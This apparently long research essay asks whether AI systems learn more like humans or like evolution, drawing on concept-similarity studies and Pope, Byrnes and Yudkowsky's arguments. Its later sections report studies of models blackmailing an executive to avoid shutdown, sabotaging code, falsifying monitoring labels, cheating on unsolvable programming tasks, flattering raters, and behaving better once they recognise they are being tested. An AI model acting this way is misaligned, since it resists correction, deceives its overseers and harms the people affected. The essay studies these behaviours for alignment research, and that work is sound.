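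The question about concepts doesn't depend much on the size of distillation's effect. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion. A small amount of well-chosen text can still change a model a great deal, particularly late in training, but the agencies say that DeepSeek sought reasoning and other specialised abilities. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of evidence that dogs resemble wolves, so a model can learn this without another model's answers. And if ρ were 0.9 with distillation and 0.8 without it, ten models would count as 1.1 observations with distillation and 1.2 without it.

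### What the four observations favour

This table shows which explanation of the match each kind of observation favours. Its judgments combine the predictions set out earlier with what researchers have found.

| Observation | What it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on human text match people | Shared text over shared process | Slightly |
| Different designs trained on the same text agree | Any of the others over shared architecture | Fairly strongly |
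| Agreement falls when the same design learns from very different text | Shared text over shared architecture | Fairly strongly |
| Learners without human text partly match people | Shared world over shared text alone | Strongly for chess, moderately for images |

A match between language models and people is about equally likely under shared text and shared process, but the pattern of where it is strong and weak leans towards shared text. Simple programs that don't learn like children can recover the broad categories, and the match is weakest for concepts that depend on the senses and movement, which people have less reason to spell out in writing.

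Mamba's features matched a transformer's almost as well as another transformer's did. This counts against shared architecture as the explanation for similar features, but it doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because the models had the same text and training task. The agreement also doesn't extend to all finer structure. Fu and colleagues' transformer and LSTM organised numbers very differently after learning from the same text.

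Parra's comparison of stories with computer code is the main evidence that agreement between models depends more on the text than on the models' design. Models of English, French and Chinese agreed weakly. That agreement slightly favours a shared world over shared wording as the explanation, but it also fits the broader version of the shared-text explanation.

AlphaZero's values for the chess pieces are the clearest evidence that a system can match some human concepts without human text. Vision networks are weaker evidence because people chose what to photograph, and satellite images produced a weaker match than everyday photographs did. Both cases fit an explanation based on a shared world better than one based on a shared way of learning.

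The shared-world and shared-text explanations are equally compatible with both analogies. Only shared process would directly support the human-learning analogy, and none of the four observations is specific evidence for it. The fourth, a match without human text, may still favor the human-learning analogy slightly. The evolution analogy also predicts convergence when a problem has few good solutions. If the match has a probability of 0.65 under the human-learning analogy and 0.5 under the evolution analogy, it favors the former by a factor of 1.3. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.125 from language models gives about 1.46, which raises the probability of the human-learning analogy from 50% to 59%. Other estimates would change this result, but only quite unusual ones would return it to 82%.

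### If the data matter most

Pope has a reply that makes much of this seem to favor his side. A reader of his objections to Yudkowsky argued that the picture of minds lying along thin strands was compatible with Yudkowsky's view. For instance, minds might vary in 40 independent ways, with all humans identical in 37 and differing in 3. Humans would still occupy a small corner of the space of minds.

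Pope answered that the training data supply much more of the information that determines what a mind is like than a network's architecture and optimiser do. Developers have got a long way towards humanlike behaviour by training networks on humanlike data. He acknowledged huge gaps between the data a language model learns from and what human brains learn to do, and found it somewhat surprising that the approach had worked so well despite them. He concluded that an AI could come very close to human minds in ways that matter without copying the quirks of the brain's design.

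There is decent evidence that data matter most. Changing the text greatly altered what Fu and colleagues' transformer learned about numbers, and Parra's switch from stories to code made networks of the same design much less alike. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch and differing only in the text they saw about AI, came out more or less aligned depending on that text. However, changing the design or the optimiser also made a clear difference in Fu and colleagues' experiments. So data seem to matter most for broad categories, while the learner matters more for how precisely and usefully it organises them.

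If Pope is right, the usual argument from humanlike concepts to the human-learning analogy is weaker, because concepts are less informative about how a system learned to the extent that its training data determined them. Pope's practical conclusion would still hold, since a system trained on human text could be fairly humanlike however it learned. But it would be humanlike because of its training data, and a supporter of the evolution analogy could accept that.

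A better argument from the primacy of data for the human-learning analogy is that what a person knows depends enormously on experience. A child who grows up speaking French in Lyon would have spoken Japanese if raised in Osaka. A genome doesn't absorb a language in this way. If changing the training text readily changes a network's concepts, the network is behaving more like something that learns within a lifetime. Suppose this sensitivity to data has a probability of 0.95 under the human-learning analogy and 0.7 under the evolution analogy. This gives a factor of about 1.4 in favour of the human-learning analogy, larger than the factor from humanlike concepts themselves.

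Natural selection also fits its products to their surroundings, which limits how strongly humanlike concepts favour the human-learning analogy. Polar bears, for example, are white because they live on ice. Buckman's version of the evolution analogy treats pretraining as a long history of many lifetimes, which we'd expect to leave detailed traces of the environment in the weights. The two analogies differ more over how quickly and in how much detail experience can change a learner, and there the enormous capacity of the weights favours the comparison with a brain.

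### How models imitate

Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed argument that language models don't learn as people do, even when they sound like us. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the training text is "a", gradient descent makes the network more likely to output "a" in that situation, because predicting the letter and writing it are the same operation.

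In a person, predicting speech is different from producing it. When you predict what a friend is about to say, your brain anticipates sounds. To say it yourself, your brain has to send commands to your larynx and tongue, and there's no simple way to translate one into the other. Byrnes argues that people copy each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that this wanting ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if it's someone you despise. A model fresh from pretraining has no such preference and continues whatever text it gets.

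Byrnes attributes about 99% of current models' competence to this kind of imitation and gives a partly made-up example. A model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before training and a 0.1% chance after pretraining. Training on people's or other models' ratings then raises the chance to 1%, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining doubles the chance about 156 times and later training about 8 times, so pretraining's share of the doublings is 95%, not 99%. He accepts that the balance could change as developers use more reinforcement learning. He also notes that models may generalise from human text in ways that people wouldn't, and that much of the text is fiction or lists of data rather than a record of how people behave.

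A related argument compares pretraining to an extremely indirect brain scan. A child learns how the world behaves by watching it, whereas a language model may learn how *people* behave by reading what they wrote, and copy the results of their thinking. If so, we should expect a good copy to resemble people very closely, and the resemblance would not be evidence about how human thinking came about.

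One reply is that people imitate automatically more often than Byrnes allows. Under extreme stress, a police officer may shoot a suspect who has already surrendered, because the officer was expecting to have to shoot. Drivers sometimes steer into the obstacle they are staring at. In these cases a prediction seems to turn into an action the person doesn't want. Byrnes answers that one similar component doesn't make a brain and a model alike, because what matters is the whole system.

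Byrnes's argument gives good grounds for doubting that models learn to *behave* as people do, but it hardly changes the probability that prediction gives models and people similar concepts. He agrees that brains learn by predicting what they will see and hear. His objection is about how predictions turn into actions, and a system could form concepts much as we do and still act for different reasons.

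### Whether current models are relevant

Most people who use these analogies want to forecast later, more powerful systems. Some think evidence from current models has almost no bearing on those systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes says current language models provide no evidence about such systems either way. The systems that worry him would get their abilities by planning and learning from reward rather than by imitating people. In his view, expecting them to resemble language models because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

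Others make the same point with older AI systems, arguing that nobody would study the computer-controlled opponents in an old shooting game, or an early program for reading handwritten digits, and assume that language models work the same way. In their view, the word "AI" hides these differences, and people are the only generally intelligent systems anyone has been able to study.

Critics answer that current systems do well at such a wide range of tasks that they have probably captured some of what makes brains capable. They add that one could also generalise from people, who mostly care about one another and haven't destroyed the world. One critic imagines that scientists worried about an alien invasion capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee, and teach it to follow instructions and summarise novels. The critic argues that this should give the scientists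 at least some comfort. The sceptic replies that a tribe might raise a puppy from a nearby city and find it loyal, and still know nothing about what the city's rulers were planning.

Relevance doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that later systems will be similar enough for today's findings to apply to them, and that otherwise the findings have no bearing at all. The update from 50% to 53% then shrinks to

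0.3 × 52.9% + 0.7 × 50% = 50.9%

Even the naive update to 82% would shrink to about 60%. Someone who dismissed current models altogether would have to put the chance near zero, which is a confident claim about how people will build future systems.

It is also reasonable to ask that a theory of later systems predict something about present ones. When a critic pressed one sceptic for a prediction that researchers could check soon, and suggested comparing brain scans of people doing different tasks, the sceptic could offer only a demanding test of ability and wasn't happy about that. Some defenders say that the theories that predict danger from later systems also predict roughly the good behaviour we see now. If they do, that behaviour isn't evidence against them. But a prediction made after the fact is easy to adjust, and a theory that fits every possible result from current models gets no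 support from any of them. Item 33, by contrast, made a claim about GPT-3 that could have turned out to be wrong.

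## Whether a result about concepts carries over to values

People mostly use these analogies to predict values. Success on concepts would be a reason to trust the human-learning analogy more on values only if much the same causes shape a system's concepts and its values. People can share a concept and still differ in their values. For example, two siblings may agree completely about what counts as a lie, even though one lies far more than the other.

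### Having a concept and being guided by it

A system *represents* honesty if its activations distinguish honest statements from deceptive ones. It can *predict* how honest people act if it infers, say, that an honest witness will admit something embarrassing. Honesty *guides* the system if it tells the truth even when a lie would serve its other goals better. A good con artist represents honesty accurately and predicts honest people well, but honesty doesn't guide his own behavior.

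Language models can show the same gap. In one test with a fictional scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also described cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI, though those models could very probably have explained what is wrong with fraud.

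Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a simpler gap between knowing and acting inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. Adding a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer lowered its accuracy to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Features that detect harm were interacting with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model could still answer the questions, but another part of the network determined whether it did.

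A feature's effect on behaviour depends on what it connects to. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour.

### Why evolution could not aim at genetic fitness

Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* gives the main argument that concepts matter to values. Natural selection could change the brain's learning process and reward circuits, but it could not directly change what a person wanted. To make people care about genetic fitness itself, it would have needed to favour reward circuits that led people to value the idea of fitness, and no ancestral human had that idea. It could only favour circuits tied to things our ancestors could learn about, such as sweet food.

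Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if those circuits also made people value fitness once biologists had described it. He compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can choose only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. AI training differs in both respects, because gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce a model's decisions, and the model will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

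Pope could only presume this in 2023, but concept studies have since given it more support. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic likewise expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. If models had no usable concept of honesty, developers training them to be honest would face the same obstacle as evolution. But the argument requires only that models have the concept, even if they got it from human text by a process nothing like human learning. It therefore weakens the evolution analogy without directly supporting the human-learning one.

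Pope explains Yudkowsky's ice cream example in a similar way. Ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured circuits that reward eating them. When a person today eats ice cream, those circuits respond and make the person more likely to seek it out again. The preference forms only because of that reward. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from a learned model whose exact workings nobody knows.

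Many people today understand genetic fitness, but hardly any of them try to maximise it, so having a concept isn't enough to make someone value what it describes. On Pope's account we should expect this, because the concept arrived long after the reward circuits had evolved. Evolution's failure to make people value fitness is therefore weak evidence about learners that have the relevant concept all along, but it also doesn't show that such learners will adopt the value.

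### Knowing and caring

Critics of this argument reply that nobody doubted an advanced AI would know what people want, and that they doubt it would care. They point out that the people who invented birth control knew where children come from but wanted other things. They also argue that even if squirrels trained to reproduce did very well, this would give little reassurance that cleverer squirrels wouldn't invent birth control.

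They extend the point to AIs trained to imitate people, arguing that the same habits of thought can lead to different conclusions in a system with different motives. For example, an AI trained to reproduce the thoughts of the mathematician John von Neumann might apply his style of thinking to its own situation, notice that it isn't human, and begin to ask what it really wants.

Defenders answer that this misstates their claim. They argue that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so training should produce an aligned system well before it produces one capable of destroying civilisation. They don't argue that a system will adopt human values merely because it knows them.

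Whether a result about concepts carries over to values depends on which other concepts training could connect to the model's behavior just as easily. A model learns about honesty from human text, but it also learns about flattery and about telling examiners what they expect. Suppose a person rewards a model's answers when they seem true. Saying what the rater believes then earns the same reward as saying what is true when the rater is right, and more when the rater is mistaken. A model with many human concepts has both the value that developers want and the alternatives that training might pick up instead, so the critics' worry still applies even if models have excellent concepts of human values.

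Concepts could still affect how widely the effects of training spread. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models someone who prescribes the actions of an agent, such as an employee, a child or an AI system, in some situations. The agent then adopts a new preference, which it follows in all other situations. It chooses the preference that minimises a weighted average of its losses, as judged by its old and new preferences.

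In a simple case, suppose the right action is always 0 and the agent initially prefers 1. Training covers 20% of situations and prescribes an action a. If losses are squared distances and both preferences count equally, then

new preference = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × a

If the trainer prescribes the right action, 0, the preference moves only to 0.8. Prescribing −0.55 teaches the wrong action in the trained situations, but it moves the preference further, to 0.69, and reduces the trainer's average loss from 0.51 to 0.44. The best training in Gao and Wolitzky's basic model over-corrects in this way.

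The calculation assumes that one preference covers every untrained situation. If the agent could have any pattern of preferences, however irregular, this spread would have no benefit, because the agent could follow its training where that applied and keep its old preference everywhere else. This suggests a link between concepts and values. If a model represents lying to a customer and lying to an auditor as the same kind of act, training against one is more likely to reduce the other. But a model with detailed concepts can also represent the difference between them.

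### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues tested this kind of spread on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model initially misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

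They then used conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. Although these were much less like the test, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a data preparation step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. These improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

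Some results suggest that the values belonged partly to a character. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Neither analogy has an obvious counterpart for this. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the original blackmail to gaps in safety training. In their account, these gaps led the model to continue the scenario like the dramatic stories about AI in its pretraining data. If they are right, the misbehaviour came more from human writing than from an alien drive.

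Lindsey is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months later, where he says alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training improves behaviour little outside the tested scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail one, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did.

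Even a perfect score on an alignment test can be misleading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0%, partly because the model had got better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activations that represents being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents found training methods that reduced ten failures, including deception, and that the improvements carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the behaviour. In that study, a tendency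 to blackmail came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using another teacher removed the tendency, but deleting the prompts did not. Values can evidently spread in ways that checking whether the model has the right concepts would not reveal.

### Changing emotions inside a model

A more direct way to connect concepts with behaviour is to change the representation of a concept and see whether the model acts differently. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each emotion, and the researchers recorded its activations as it processed them. They calculated a direction for each emotion as

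direction = average activations for this emotion's stories − average across all emotions

They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. To *steer* the model, they added a small amount of one direction to its activations while it ran.

They used an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that this version blackmailed someone in 22% of runs of scenarios like the email one. Adding "desperate" at 5% of the typical size of the activations raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to 0%. On programming tasks that could not be completed honestly, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly increased. In some of the cases where it cheated, its written reasoning was calm and methodical and showed no sign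 of what was influencing it.

Steering also changed which activities the model said it would prefer. The researchers ranked 64 activities with Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players by their results against each other. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that would take an activity from being chosen half the time to about 77% of the time.

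The effects were recognisably human. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but under extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. A concept of emotion learned mostly from writing about people can therefore influence a model's own behaviour. This is the best evidence that results about concepts have some bearing on values.

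Barenholtz found that simple word vectors could separate sentences about pain from closely matched sentences about other things, but notes that word vectors can't account for experiments in which steering changes behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested, including some that hadn't been trained as assistants. This fits Anthropic's view that the emotion directions come from pretraining.

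*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering moved behaviour the intended way on average but often had the opposite effect on individual prompts, especially when the model had no consistent direction for the behaviour. Steering can also push activations into states they would seldom reach without it. There is some evidence against this concern for desperation, because in one programming task the desperation direction became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once a cheat had passed the tests.

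The emotion results are weak evidence for the human-learning analogy, because shared text can explain them. A model that predicts stories has to learn what desperate people do, and it may draw on the same knowledge when it writes an assistant's words. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains.

Humanlike motives aren't necessarily safe, since people sometimes blackmail others out of desperation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Predicting that a system's values will be strange is therefore different from predicting that they will be dangerous.

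### Evidence that would separate the analogies

Concept studies measure how a model groups things, and models with the same groupings can have different preferences. AlphaZero's training runs, for example, settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in values. After pretraining, they trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. An odd-one-out test about everyday objects such as tomatoes and tables probably wouldn't distinguish those models.

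Li and colleagues' method could also help test Pope's argument, if researchers varied *when* a model learns about a value. They could invent a value, describe it in a set of documents, and reward behaviour that fits both the value and some simpler cue. One group of models would read the documents before the rewards and the other group afterwards. They would then test both groups in situations where the value and the cue conflict. If Pope is right, the first group should follow the value more often, while the second should mostly keep following the cue, as people kept their taste for sugar after learning about genetic fitness. If both groups followed the cue equally often, learning the concept before the rewards would make little difference, and evolution's failure would be a more relevant warning.

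The analogies also differ over where unwanted values come from. Pope's account of ice cream implies that a bad preference should usually trace back to something that training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares expect preferences that would be hard to predict even for someone who knew what training had rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to predict a model's traits from its rewards, then check the predictions in unfamiliar situations and in more capable models. Accurate predictions would favour Pope's account. Predictions that got worse as models became more capable would favour the evolution analogy, even if every model still sorted animals and furniture exactly as people do.
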